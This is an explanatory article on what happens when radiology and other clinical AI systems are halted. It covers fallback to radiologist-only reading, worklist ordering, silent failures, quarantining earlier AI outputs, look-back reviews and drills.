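# Returning work to human clinicians when a medical AI system is halted

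## What does it mean to halt a clinical AI system, and what work returns to people?

Radiology departments use artificial intelligence (AI) software to move urgent scans to the front of the queue, mark suspected abnormalities on images, draft reports and, in some programmes, do a reading that a doctor would otherwise do. A *halt* is any stop in the clinical use of such a system, temporary or permanent. The software's work then goes back to people, or nobody does it. A hospital that has planned for a halt has a *fallback mode*, a defined way of working when the AI stops. In *radiologist-only mode*, for instance, radiologists prioritise, read and report studies without any AI output. How much work returns to people depends largely on where the software was used in the workflow between the scanner and the doctor who requested the scan.

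### From the scanner to the referring doctor

In a hypothetical small emergency department at two in the morning, one radiologist is on call for the whole hospital. The department has one CT (computed tomography) scanner, which builds cross-sectional pictures from X-rays. It also has *triage AI*, software that moves suspected urgent studies up the reading list, in this case head scans with signs of bleeding. A 70-year-old man has fallen and hit his head, and the emergency doctor requests a CT.

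The steps that follow have standard names in *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025), the Royal College of Radiologists' guide for British departments. Someone in radiology first checks the request, and if the study uses radiation, UK law requires a human to justify it. The radiographer, who operates the scanner, then acquires the images and sends them to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), from which workstations across the hospital retrieve them. A separate database, the radiology information system (RIS), holds the request, the appointment, the study's status and usually the report text. Once the images are ready, a status change in the RIS or PACS marks the study as ready for reporting, and it joins the *worklist*, the ordered list of studies waiting for a radiologist.

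The radiologist opens the images beside any earlier ones, dictates a report and signs it. Hospitals also call a signed report "verified", "authorised" or "signed off"; the College recommends "completed" as the clearest plain word. In an emergency, a trainee may issue a provisional report, which doctors can act on while a senior checks it. Later additions go in an addendum at the end, leaving the original text unchanged. The report then goes to the referring doctor. Under the American College of Radiology's guidance on communicating findings, that doctor shares the responsibility for obtaining the report and acting on it. Emergency doctors may also look at the images themselves before any report exists, and in the early hours theirs may be the only human reading for some time.

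AI usually joins this path just after the scan. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a draft second edition, describes a separately hosted platform that takes images from the PACS, runs one or more algorithms on them, and returns marked-up images to the PACS and text findings to the RIS. The radiographer's "exam completed" status commonly puts a study on the radiologist's worklist. When AI is used, that status instead starts the analysis, and the study moves onto the worklist when the platform sends a message that the analysis is complete. The College wants this order so that the AI results are ready when the radiologist starts. If the platform stops working, however, studies could fail to reach the worklist unless someone has built a way to bypass it.

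### What disappears, role by role

Two figures describe how well detection software performs, and they also help to show what a halt takes away. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with a condition whom the software flags. *Specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the software leaves unflagged. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, gives the formulas:

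- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

TP and FP are true and false positives (correct and mistaken flags), and TN and FN are true and false negatives. Suppose the small department scans 1,000 heads, of which 100 have a bleed. The software flags 90 of the 100, a sensitivity of 90%. It flags 45 of the other 900 by mistake and leaves 855 unflagged, a specificity of 95%. In total, it flags 135 scans and leaves 865 unflagged.

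Halting triage software removes its ordering of the reading queue. Under the US regulation on this software, as FindLaw reproduces it, the device does not take cases out of the queue or mark a location on the image, and the standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) product classification, the device also gives no information from its analysis beyond the triage or notification itself. So a radiologist reads all 1,000 scans with or without the software. While it runs, it moves 90 of the 100 bleeds up the queue, and the other ten wait their turn. After a halt, all 100 wait their turn unless a person spots the urgency from the request, the patient or the images. The work that returns to people is sorting the scans before the reading starts.

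*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* distinguishes triage software that reorders the worklist from software that only shows a notification beside it. Halting a notification tool removes the pop-ups and leaves the list's order unchanged, but after a reordering tool is halted, the study at the top may be there only because it is the oldest. Under the College's draft on RIS and PACS, radiologists filter and sort their worklists by a field that holds the AI's findings. After a halt, that field stays empty for new studies, so a radiologist who still filters on it could miss them.

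Software that marks findings on an image the radiologist also reads supplies a second opinion. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement from five radiology societies, describes several modes of use. In concurrent mode the marks are visible while the radiologist reads, and in second-reader mode they appear after the radiologist has formed a view. In both modes the radiologist searches the whole image, so a halt removes the chance that the software will catch something the radiologist missed. In first-reader mode, if the radiologist looks only at what the software has picked out, a halt returns the search to the radiologist. Some tools also take measurements, such as the volume of a lung nodule, and without them someone must measure by hand or leave the number out.

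"Second reader" has another sense in breast screening, where several European programmes have two people read each mammogram independently and a third person or a panel settle disagreements. If AI takes one of the two places, a halt removes half of the reading. For 100 women, two human readers make 200 readings; with AI in one seat, people make 100. When the software stops, the programme must find another 100 human readings or let one reader decide alone, which is a different screening test from the one it was offering the day before. (Disagreements between readers come on top of these counts.)

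Report drafting looks like the mildest loss, since it returns only typing to radiologists. The College's draft requires them to verify any report that a large language model has written, so they should already be reading the images themselves. But some tools insert results as well as prose. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes one that enters the AI's results into the report through a dictation macro, a stored command that fills in a template. With the AI off, a radiologist has to produce those entries or delete them. The size of the loss depends on whether the radiologist was reading the images and then correcting the draft, or mainly correcting the draft.

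AI takes over the most work when it clears normal studies that no human reads. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a 2025 news article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol in which a screening system could clear normal results and pass only abnormal ones to a radiologist. Brady and colleagues call software "autonomous" if it makes diagnostic decisions without direct human oversight, and "augmentative" if it works with a radiologist. In 2024 they counted only a few approved autonomous products, in limited markets. Halting a system that clears studies on its own removes the only reading those studies get. Purely as arithmetic, if the head-scan software had this role, it would clear the 865 unflagged scans, and switching it off would return 865 readings for which no one had set aside time. The ten bleeds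 it misses, which a radiologist reaches late under triage, would not be seen by anyone in radiology if the software cleared those scans.

AI does other jobs in radiology too. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides the published applications among nine stages, from choosing the examination to following up the patient, and includes scheduling and billing. Halting a scheduling or billing system mostly returns clerical work to people, though a lost follow-up reminder can matter as much as a missed finding.

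### Outage, suspension and withdrawal

An *outage* is an unplanned halt caused by a failure, such as a server crash, a dropped network link or an expired licence. The first person to notice may be a radiologist whose list looks odd. A *suspension* is a deliberate halt that may be reversed. In its monitoring guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists says a department might choose a "temporary suspension pending review" if sensitivity falls or disagreement between the AI and radiologists rises. A *withdrawal* is a permanent halt, perhaps because a better product has arrived or the supplier has dropped the old one. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls this "sunsetting" and assigns it to the same local governance group that selects and monitors the tools.

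A department can plan a withdrawal months ahead and hire for it, whereas an outage comes without warning. A suspension may start with an hour's notice and have no end date, which makes staffing hard. One kind of halt can also turn into another, as when an outage uncovers a fault and the hospital decides to leave the system off.

Halts also differ in *scope*, which can be one case, one scanner, one site, one function or the whole system. The smallest is a *deferral*, which passes a single case to a clinician because the AI's input or output failed a check. Brady and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a tool that detects bleeding in the head performs badly, and records link the problem to one CT machine after a software upgrade. The hospital could then stop the AI on that machine and keep it on the others. A narrow halt returns less work, but staff must remember which scans the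 AI has analysed.

### Failures that show and failures that do not

A failure is visible when the platform goes down and results stop arriving, or when a study comes back with the status "rejected" and a reason, such as poor image quality. In both cases, staff know they have no AI result and can act accordingly. The American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to provide the status and reason for rejected studies.

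In a *silent failure*, the AI keeps producing plausible but wrong results. The British monitoring guidance describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade of the mammography software tripled the AI's recall rate to nearly half of all studies, although the AI had not changed. The error was large enough for the clinical team to notice. In a second case, a department ran the same scans through the old and new versions of a tool that measures lung nodules. Each result would have looked ordinary on its own, but the two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in size was large enough to alter follow-up decisions.

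Misses are harder to notice than false alarms. If sensitivity in the small emergency department fell from 90% to 50%, the software would raise 95 flags per 1,000 scans instead of 135. A radiologist on a night shift could easily assume that fewer patients had the condition that month. Brady and colleagues point out that software may give inaccurate results for some time before there is enough data to confirm the fault. They also recommend tracking the cases that the AI never processed, since the software may have analysed and passed an unflagged scan or may never have received it.

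A case in the British guidance illustrates this ambiguity. A busy emergency department uses AI to triage head CTs, and a child with a bleed comes in. The tool is not approved for children and does not prioritise the scan. The radiographer sees the abnormality at the scanner but says nothing, assuming that the AI will flag it, and the report arrives several hours late. The software has worked as intended, but staff have misunderstood what the lack of an alert means. The department keeps the tool for adults and sets its reporting system to move every child's head scan to the top of the list.

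A silent failure returns more work to clinicians than a visible one. When a failure is visible, the halt comes at about the same time as the trouble, and clinicians take over only the scans still to come. When a failure is silent, the halt comes late, perhaps by weeks, and clinicians also have to go back to patients whose scans the faulty software has already handled.

### Why "off" is not a safe state

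In safety engineering, a *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without unacceptable danger to anyone. A train that loses its signal can brake, because standing still on a protected track is usually safe. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so if one of its systems fails, it must keep flying by some other means. Clinical AI is closer to the aircraft, because an emergency department must keep treating patients when its software stops.

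Suppose the on-call radiologist distrusts the triage AI and has it switched off while three head scans are on its platform. If the worklist shows scans only after it receives an "analysis complete" message, those three won't appear. The scans already on the list remain in the order the AI gave them, so a bleed it missed may still be near the bottom. Meanwhile, a man who fell is in a cubicle, and an ambulance is bringing another patient. Switching off the AI has not in itself made any of these patients safer, and it may have left those whose scans are on the platform worse off.

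The software's earlier outputs also remain in the records. Some AI platforms return their marks as a layer that the radiologist can switch off, while others return a *secondary capture*, a new image with the marks permanently embedded in it. The findings are also stored as text in the RIS, and a colleague may have used them in a report that is already signed. Some practices send AI output straight into the patient's record, while others have a qualified person review it first. The American College of Radiology asks practices to consider this choice, which determines how far a wrong result can spread before someone stops it. Switching off the software does not withdraw any of these outputs, so someone has to decide whether to *quarantine* them, that is, hold them where nobody can see or act on them.

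Brady and colleagues ask institutions to have a way to disable autonomous AI swiftly when it fails. They also ask for a plan, for any model, that sets out who is told about a failure, what happens next and the "mode of operation" while people assess the fault. An off switch meets only the first request. So far as a hospital has a safe state, it is a fallback mode that has actually begun, with the stranded scans back on the worklist, a person sorting them, and everyone on shift aware of the change. That includes the radiographer, who might otherwise see a bleed on the console and leave it for the software to flag.

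## How does a radiologist-only mode work?

In radiologist-only mode, only the AI has stopped. The scanners, the PACS and the RIS still work, so radiologists can open images, dictate reports and send them. However, the worklist may be in the wrong order, and some scans may have no reader. Losing the hospital's whole network is a bigger emergency and needs a different plan. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a 2025 paper by American medical physicists, describes a hospital where radiologists wrote reports on paper and viewed images on the scanner's console after a ransomware attack.

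### Making the switch

The switch to radiologist-only mode begins when somebody notices that the AI has stopped. In *RAISE*, a proposal for keeping radiology AI safe throughout its working life, Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) propose alerting a system administrator whenever an analysis fails or runs longer than the service agreement allows. That alert may never arrive if the fault lies in the hospital's own equipment. In *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, a 2026 study from an emergency department, doctors went without the AI on about 16 study days because of failed hard drives, accidental server shutdowns and firewall problems, although the AI software itself had no fault. The worklist therefore needs its own alarm, which compares the scans sent with the results received. For example, if results normally arrive within two minutes, the alarm could go off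 when a scan has no result after ten.

Someone must also have the authority to suspend the AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a radiology example in which that authority lies with senior radiologists, the leads for each type of imaging, safety teams and system designers. Few of them will be in the hospital overnight, so the on-call radiologist needs standing permission to stop the AI without their approval, even if only the senior group may restart it.

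The department then stops sending scans to the AI platform and blocks new results from coming back. If it blocks only the outgoing scans, a server that recovers may work through its backlog and send two-hour-old results to a worklist that the radiologist has since sorted by hand. Results that arrived before the halt may also need quarantine, which is a separate job. If scans normally wait for an "analysis complete" message before joining the worklist, the radiographer's "exam completed" status now has to add them directly. Someone also has to find and release the scans already stuck on the platform.

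Everyone who uses the AI's results needs to know about the halt, including people who rely on the absence of an alert. The message should give the function that has stopped, the time it stopped, the scans affected and what each person should do now. For example, the radiographer should phone the radiologist about anything alarming on the console. A banner on the worklist is safer than a single message, because a radiologist who logs in from home at three will have missed an announcement made at two. Joseph (2025), in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI*, describes a lung-nodule tool that would alert radiologists, case by case, when its results were unavailable. The preprint mixes reported results with an assumed example, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it works.

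Next comes the order of the worklist. One method gives each request an urgency class with a target time for reading, then sorts the list by the time left:

time left = target time − time already waited

Suppose three scans are waiting and each takes ten minutes to read. The figures are invented.

- A drowsy patient on blood thinners has a 30-minute target and has waited 5 minutes, which leaves 25.
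- An alert patient who fell has a 60-minute target and has waited 50 minutes, which leaves 10.
- A ward patient with a chest CT has a four-hour target and has waited three hours, which leaves 60.

If the radiologist sorts by urgency class alone, the drowsy patient comes first and the alert patient's report is ready after 20 minutes, ten minutes late. Sorting by time left puts the alert patient first, and all three reports meet their targets. But many radiologists would refuse to keep a drowsy patient on blood thinners waiting to meet a target. Sorting by class also means that on a busy night the least urgent scans may never reach the top of the list. A sensible compromise is to read immediate threats to life first, sort everything else by time left, and let the radiologist overrule the list.

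Any such ordering rule is limited by the information in the request. "Head CT, fall" could describe either of the first two patients. The plan should therefore include phone calls from the radiographer and the emergency doctor as part of the rule.

If the AI had replaced a human reading, the department has to restore that reading and find someone to do it. Cardoso and colleagues propose software that assigns cases by sub-specialty and availability, notifies the radiologist and tracks how many extra cases each person has. They designed it for single cases that the AI passes to a person, but the same rules could work during a wider halt. A hospital with one radiologist on call has nobody else to assign cases to, so its plan has to name an outside reader, such as a neighbouring hospital or a remote reporting company, and say how long the queue can get before the radiologist should call for help.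 The outside reader also needs enough staff to take the extra cases.

Finally, the department should log when the halt began and ended, who ordered it and which scans people read without AI. Mistakes in this log can distort later checks on the software. Suppose the AI processes 900 of 1,000 head scans and is off for the other 100. It flags 81 of the 90 bleeds in the 900 scans, a sensitivity of 90%. The other 100 scans include ten bleeds. If the log records those 100 scans as processed but not flagged, the AI appears to have caught only 81 of 100 bleeds, a sensitivity of 81%. The department might then suspend the software for a fault it does not have.

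### "Found nothing" and "did not run"

The same confusion can harm patients during the halt itself. In the previous section's example, 1,000 head scans included 100 bleeds, and the software left 865 scans unflagged, ten of them with bleeds. A scan that the software analysed and left unflagged therefore had a 1.2% chance of showing a bleed, while a scan it never analysed has a 10% chance, more than eight times as high. If both look the same on the worklist, a radiologist may leave the unanalysed scan until later because it seems to have passed a check.

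Sorting the worklist by AI findings makes this worse. Synapse's *Viewing AI Findings in the Worklist and PowerJacket*, a user guide for a radiology worklist, describes a sortable triage column that shows a red star when the software has found something urgent. If the AI stops halfway through the night, the earlier starred scans can stay at the top while new, unanalyzed scans collect below them.

Synapse also has status icons for scans that are queued, in progress, complete, and failed or rejected. These help a radiologist interpret a missing star, but the failure icon appears only when the AI platform reports a failure. A platform that has lost its connection can't report anything, and its scans could stay "in progress" all night, so the worklist needs a time limit after which it marks unfinished scans as failed. IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise) publishes specifications for exchanging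 medical data. Its specification for AI results also treats these matters separately, with one section on negative and partial results and another on the difference between results and workflow status.

A fuller display would separate six situations:

| Status on the screen | What has happened | What it means for this scan |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The software flagged the scan | Read it early, and remember that the flag may be wrong |
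| No target finding | The software analysed the scan and raised no flag | The condition it looks for is less likely; other conditions are as likely as before |
| Rejected | The scan falls outside the software's approved use, or its quality is too poor | No AI check; running it again is unlikely to help unless the images change |
| Failed | The analysis broke off or passed its time limit | No AI check; a second attempt may work |
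| Waiting | The software has not finished | No AI check yet |
| AI halted | The department has stopped using the software | No AI check; use the fallback mode |

The words "no target finding" matter too. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) quotes a regulator who said that even software that can recognise a hundred abnormalities "doesn't recognise 'normal'". A tool that looks for bleeding may correctly find none in a patient with a brain tumour. If the screen shows "normal", or if a report template prints a reassuring sentence whenever the AI field is empty, the doctor who ordered the scan may mistake that message for a complete reading.

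### A fallback for each kind of AI

When triage software stops, a radiologist still reads every scan, so the department needs a new way to order the queue but no extra readers. Suppose twelve head scans are waiting, one shows a bleed, and each takes ten minutes to read. If the software put the bleed first, its report would be ready in ten minutes. Without the software, the bleed could be anywhere in the queue, and its report would take 65 minutes on average. Sorting the scans by request and by phone calls recovers some of that difference. If the software only showed pop-ups, the radiographer has to phone instead.

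Some software marks findings for a radiologist who also searches the whole image. When the software is halted, that radiologist can carry on alone if a single reading was the department's standard before it bought the software. If the department has since dropped a human check because the AI seemed to make it unnecessary, such as a colleague's review of overnight reports, it has to restore that check. A radiologist who had been looking only at areas the software picked out will need more time for each scan to search the whole image.

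If a breast-screening programme has replaced one of its two human readers with AI, a second person has to take over when the AI is halted. The remaining reader can't supply an independent second reading just by being more careful. If no second reader is free, the programme can usually hold the result for a few days. An emergency department can't delay the result of a head scan, so it has to send out one radiologist's report at once. If its standard is two readings, a colleague can do the second in the morning.

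**Clearing normal scans.** Software that clears scans without a human reading them needs the strictest fallback. While it is halted, a radiologist needs to read each scan it would have cleared and sign any "normal" result before it goes out. Radiologists should read unflagged scans in full even when the list is long, because the AI has not checked them.

Radiologists can measure by hand, but they should not treat a hand measurement as directly comparable with an earlier AI one. A lung nodule that the AI measured at 7 mm in March and a radiologist measures at 8 mm in October may not have grown. It is safer to measure both scans by hand and note the method in the report. Radiologists go back to dictation in place of drafting tools, and someone switches off any template that fills in AI results automatically.

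Doctors outside radiology may also use AI, for example to look for fractures before a formal report is ready. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 protocol for a trial in emergency departments and minor injury units, says that staff follow the standard care pathway if the software goes down or does not process an X-ray. The emergency clinician interprets the X-ray unaided, and a radiologist or reporting radiographer issues the final report later, as they also do when the AI is working. The research team logs every instance.

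### How much to stop

The platform in Cardoso and colleagues' scheme checks both the scan and the result to decide whether to defer an individual case. Before the analysis, it confirms that the scan is of the right type and body part, that the scanner settings are within limits and that the image is clear enough. Afterwards, it checks the result for problems such as high uncertainty, disagreement between two independent models or an impossible measured volume. If the result fails a check, the platform withholds it, passes the case to a suitable clinician with the reason, and notes the deferral in the patient's record. Cardoso and colleagues warn that deferral can delay care, leave gaps in the workflow and add to clinicians' work, so they want it to operate inside the existing reporting system.

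Their paper proposes such a system but reports no test of how many errors it would catch. Checks based on uncertainty can let errors through because, as a technology developer told Macrae, neural networks can be "highly confident *and* wrong". Deferral suits faults that can be detected in a single scan, such as a blurred image or an unsupported scanner setting, but it is a poor defence against a fault that makes every result slightly wrong without lowering the system's confidence.

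A rise in deferrals can also show that a wider halt is necessary. Cardoso and colleagues recommend tracking the deferral rate and the reasons for deferral. In a department with 200 scans a day, a rise from 2% to 20% means 40 deferred cases a day instead of four. Clinicians are then already doing much of the work, but without a banner, a new ordering rule or extra staff. A department could set a deferral rate at which it switches the whole function to radiologist-only mode.

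If a fault affects one of four equally busy scanners, stopping the AI on that scanner alone returns a quarter as much work to radiologists as a full halt would, and patients on the other scanners keep the benefit of the software. However, a full halt is easier to explain. Staff on a night shift are less likely to misunderstand or forget "the AI is off" than "the AI is off for scanner two, except for chest scans."

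With triage software, a narrow halt can also be unfair to the patients it is meant to protect. Suppose the AI stops on scanner A but continues on scanner B. Every flagged scan from B now moves ahead of the unanalysed scans from A, even though one flag in three was wrong in the earlier example. A patient with a bleed who was scanned on A may wait longer than under a full halt, when people would sort all scans by the same rule. A department that chooses the narrow halt has to rank urgent requests from A equally with AI flags from B.

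For triage and second-opinion tools, it makes sense to start with a full halt and narrow it once someone has found the cause. A full halt of these tools returns a manageable amount of work, while a narrow one helps only if the department has correctly guessed which scans the fault affects. If the software clears scans on its own or replaces one of two readers, stopping it everywhere may return more readings than people can do, so the department has a stronger reason to find out quickly which scans are affected.

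### When there is no old way to return to

Every fallback so far depends on an earlier way of working, and Macrae's study gives reasons to doubt that it will still exist. He interviewed 35 people involved with healthcare AI in England between 2019 and 2021, 17 of them in regulatory or national governance roles. Participants worried about *failure cascades*, in which a problem in one part of a system spreads quickly to others and leaves few chances to intervene. One possible cause was the sudden loss of an important AI system because of a technical fault or the supplier's closure.

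The danger comes from redesigning care around what the AI can do. Macrae's participants gave the example of software that provides scan results within seconds, while the patient is still in the room, when results used to take weeks. A hypothetical chest clinic adopts such a tool and books patients for an X-ray, a result and, if necessary, a CT scan in one visit. After a year, it closes its follow-up clinic and stops sending results by letter. Then the AI fails at ten in the morning with thirty patients booked. A radiologist could read the X-rays, but not within seconds and perhaps not that day. Patients who go home without a result have no appointment to come back to, and the CT slots go unused while the list for later in the week grows. Another supplier's AI can't simply take over because, as the participants pointed out, these systems are highly specialised and closely tied to particular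 clinical settings.

Macrae calls the remedy *failure isolators*, features that help people identify a failure and keep it from spreading. His participants wanted AI to have a specific function and regular safety audits. In the chest clinic, an isolator might be a radiologist with protected time to read the most worrying X-rays during an outage, and a working system for recalling the other patients. Both cost money even when the AI works, and a manager looking for savings may see them as waste. Participants also worried about services that keep no staff or skills in reserve, which Macrae calls *autonomy reliance*. They worried much less where, in one manager's words, "everything eventually gets a human report".

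Macrae's interviews recorded what informed people feared, but were not meant to count how many hospitals have lost their old pathways. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it suggests that telling staff to return to standard care will not always be enough. That instruction works in the fracture trial because usual practice continues throughout as the comparison. In the chest clinic, standard care now includes the AI, so the fallback has to be a new pathway with its own rooms, appointments and staff.

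### Questions to settle before buying

A hospital has the most influence over these arrangements before it signs a contract. Omoumi, Ducarouge and colleagues (2021), in *To buy or not to buy*, set out the ECLAIR guidelines, a list of questions for radiology departments to put to AI suppliers. On downtime, they suggest asking:

- whether staff could still read the relevant images by other means if the product were down
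- how repairs work, how long they take and who pays
- what uptime the supplier guarantees for its servers
- how staff can check the processing status of a particular scan
- how the supplier handles malfunctions, and whether it monitors for them or relies on users to report them

An uptime guarantee of 99% still allows more than three and a half days a year without the software. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, overloaded processors stopped all analysis for 14 days in 2023, which alone would bring a year's uptime down to about 96%. The guarantee also covers only the supplier's servers, so it would not have covered the hospital drives and firewall that interrupted the children's fracture study.

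A supplier also can't fully answer the question of whether images can be read by other means. The answer will usually be yes, because the images will nearly always be in the PACS. But the hospital has to determine whether a radiologist is free to read them and whether the result will arrive in time for the patient's next appointment. Omoumi and colleagues tell buyers to identify every role that the software changes, including non-physicians such as technicians. Hospitals can use the same list to see whom to tell when the software stops.

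More recently, the council of the American College of Radiology (2026) approved the practice parameter for imaging AI mentioned in the previous section. According to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*, it applies to doctors, technologists, physicists, IT teams and administrators, and covers the choice of tools, evaluation before use, continuing monitoring and privacy. Facilities that follow it can earn a quality designation from the College. Such a scheme could require evidence that a department has practised its fallback mode, which would give managers a reason to spend time on drills.

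### Testing the plan with drills

A drill can start as a discussion in which the radiologist on call, a radiographer, an emergency doctor and someone from IT each say what they would do if the AI stopped on an imaginary night. This takes an hour and often reveals missing phone numbers or a step that only one person knows how to perform. To find out whether scans still reach the worklist when the "analysis complete" message is missing, the department has to actually switch off the AI's output, preferably on a quiet weekday with extra staff present.

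A radiologist-only mode can keep some protection for patients by running the software in the background, with its results hidden from everyone except one observer. If the AI flags a scan that has been waiting too long, the observer steps in. Staff can check the route from scanner to worklist with a test scan for an invented patient. Working hospitals can also schedule periods without the AI. In the children's fracture study, the emergency department used its AI only on alternate days, which gave doctors regular practice at working without it.

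The drill should measure each delay separately. Suppose the AI's output stops at 10:00, someone notices at 10:12, the banner appears at 10:20, and the last stuck scan reaches the worklist at 10:35. A single figure of 35 minutes would hide that the first 12 passed before anyone noticed. Shortening that delay would take a better alarm rather than more staff training.

Accounting for every scan is just as important. At any moment during the drill, the following should be true:

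scans acquired = scans reported + scans on the worklist + scans that someone is deliberately holding

Suppose radiographers have acquired 40 scans during a drill. Radiologists have reported 31, six are still on the list and one is on hold, so two are missing. The department should not count the drill as a success until it has found them.

The drill should report the longest wait in each urgency class as well as the average, because an average can hide a dangerous delay. If 19 scans wait 20 minutes each and one waits four hours, the average is 31 minutes, which looks acceptable. The drill should also count the AI results that got through the block, the human readings that the AI had replaced and nobody restored, and the staff who did not know that the AI was off. A few short questions at the end of the shift can identify those staff. Under the fracture trial's protocol, local research teams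 do a similar check. They monitor whether the AI is on or off as planned and how clinicians use its output, with additional oversight from the PACS teams.

A two-hour drill can test the switch to radiologist-only mode, but it provides little evidence of how a department would cope with a two-week halt. People can work faster for a morning, skip a meeting or postpone routine scans. A longer drill would test their endurance but expose more patients to delay, so most departments will have to use their workload and staffing to estimate how they would cope.

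### A deadline outside radiology

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) offers an example of a fallback when AI helps to decide the timing of care. The patient takes hormones so that several eggs mature at once, and doctors then choose when to give the "trigger", an injection that prepares the eggs for collection about a day and a half later. If they give it too early, many eggs may be immature, and if they wait too long, they may lose some. Chang (2026), in *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, notes that clinics have to return to manual protocols when a cloud-based AI system fails while they are timing the trigger or scheduling embryo transfers.

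In the manual version, the doctor looks at the patient's ultrasound measurements and hormone levels and applies the clinic's usual rule. Someone may also have to take the measurements by hand. Chang reports that one ultrasound tool cut the time for marking follicles, the fluid-filled sacs in which eggs grow, by a factor of 2.5. If manual marking takes ten minutes and the tool takes four, a clinic with 20 patients in a morning needs two extra hours on the day the tool fails. Unlike a screening programme, the clinic can't hold the cases until next week, because waiting means deciding not to give the injection yet.

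Some automated systems can use a much cruder fallback. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes Oralytics, a study of software that encourages people to look after their teeth. When its algorithm couldn't retrieve the data it needed, the system chose at random among the available options. That is reasonable when the choice is whether to send someone a reminder, but a fertility clinic needs to fall back on a doctor who has the right information.

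For IVF, Chang recommends a documented manual protocol, a contract that sets the level of service, and software that runs on the clinic's own computers with a connection to the cloud. Local software would keep working if the internet failed, but the clinic's own equipment can fail too. In the children's fracture study, the AI ran on the hospital's premises, and the hospital's equipment caused the interruptions. Of the three, only the written protocol works whichever computer fails. The doctor still needs to see the patient's measurements to use it, so a clinic might print them each afternoon for everyone who may need the injection that night.

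## What should happen to results the AI has already produced?

The AI's results from the hours and days before a halt remain in place. Some are still on the AI platform, others are in half-written reports, and a few have already helped a doctor decide to send a patient home. Staff should sort the results by stage before deleting or hiding any, because the stage a result has reached determines what they can still do about it.

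### Six states of an output

The scheme below suits triage and second-opinion software that may have been giving wrong results. It includes a *look-back*, a review of patients whose care the software may have affected before the halt. The department names a senior radiologist as look-back lead to run the review.

| State at the halt | Action | Owner | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan queued for the AI | Cancel the analysis and put the scan on the worklist | PACS administrator, or on-call IT at night | Scan number and time of release |
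| AI still processing the scan | Block the result and put the scan on the worklist | PACS administrator, or on-call IT at night | Software version and how far the analysis got |
| Result returned, nobody has seen it | Hide the result, keep a copy, and have a radiologist read the scan | On-call radiologist | The result, where copies went, and who hid it |
| Result seen, report unsigned | Take out the AI's text and numbers, then read the images afresh | Reporting radiologist | Who saw what, and whether the reading changed |
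| Report signed | Add the patient to the look-back and correct the report if necessary | Look-back lead | AI result, first report, second reading |
| Patient treated or reassured | Review the treatment or call the patient back | Treating doctor, with the look-back lead | What changed, what the patient heard, and the outcome |

After a simple outage with no sign of wrong results, the department needs only the first two rows. A result can be in several states at once. For example, a flag the radiologist has not opened may already have reached the emergency doctor. In that case, the department follows the row for the copy that has travelled furthest.

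AI results in draft reports are easy to overlook. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a University of Pennsylvania liver-screening tool that enters density measurements in the report. If someone later hides the AI's images in the PACS, the measurements and any sentences based on them stay in the draft until the radiologist deletes them.

Nobody can withdraw an alert already sent to a phone, so someone has to call the recipient and explain which result is in doubt. The Royal College of Radiologists' draft on reporting workflows favours a process in which an urgent AI finding raises the scan's priority on the worklist and the radiologist decides whether to send a critical alert. This leaves fewer people to call than when the software messages the stroke team directly.

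To find copies of results in other systems, the department needs to know where the software sends them. The American College of Radiology asks practices to document the routing rules for each model's inputs and outputs. During a halt, staff can use that document as a list of places to check.

### How quarantine protects patients

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a formal framework for using AI in safety-critical work, describes a *gate*, a rule that decides whether to admit an AI output:

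- if the gate admits the output, released output = AI output
- if the gate rejects it, released output = whatever the fallback produces, which may be nothing

Quarantining the results is equivalent to setting the gate to reject all of them until someone has looked at the scans. Under the framework, rejecting a result does not ensure that the fallback delivers one, or that what it delivers is correct. If a hospital hides sixty AI results and assigns nobody to read the scans, it protects those patients from wrong AI results but leaves them with no results.

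Held results also need to be preserved. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a proposal modelled on the meetings at which doctors review deaths and complications, puts preserving evidence before the multidisciplinary review of a failure. However, the Pennsylvania server automatically deletes its images a week after processing, and the system in Joseph's lung-nodule example clears the marked images after 24 hours. The original scans stay in the PACS, but investigators may lose the marked output and the exact set of images the software received. Switching off the deletion timers is therefore one of the first jobs in a halt.

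No published standard appears to cover how a hospital should quarantine pending AI results when a system is halted. The Royal College of Radiologists' monitoring guidance covers suspension and a targeted review of affected cases, but it has no step for outputs still in the pipeline. The American College's practice parameter has no such step either.

The nearest technical mechanism, IHE's *Imaging Object Change Management*, is older and more general. A system that needs to withdraw an image creates a *rejection note*, an electronic document listing the withdrawn items and the reason, such as patient safety. The PACS then stops returning those items in searches, and other systems that hold copies apply the same note. If the PACS does not support the scheme, it passes the note along, and a viewing program that does support it can still hide the items. IHE's *Image Object Change Management Extension*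 applies the method to discs, imported studies and sharing between organisations.

A rejection note could quickly hide a marked-up image, but it would not remove a finding stored as text in the RIS or a number in a draft report. It also marks the image as rejected, while a hospital in the first hour of a halt usually wants only to suspend its use.

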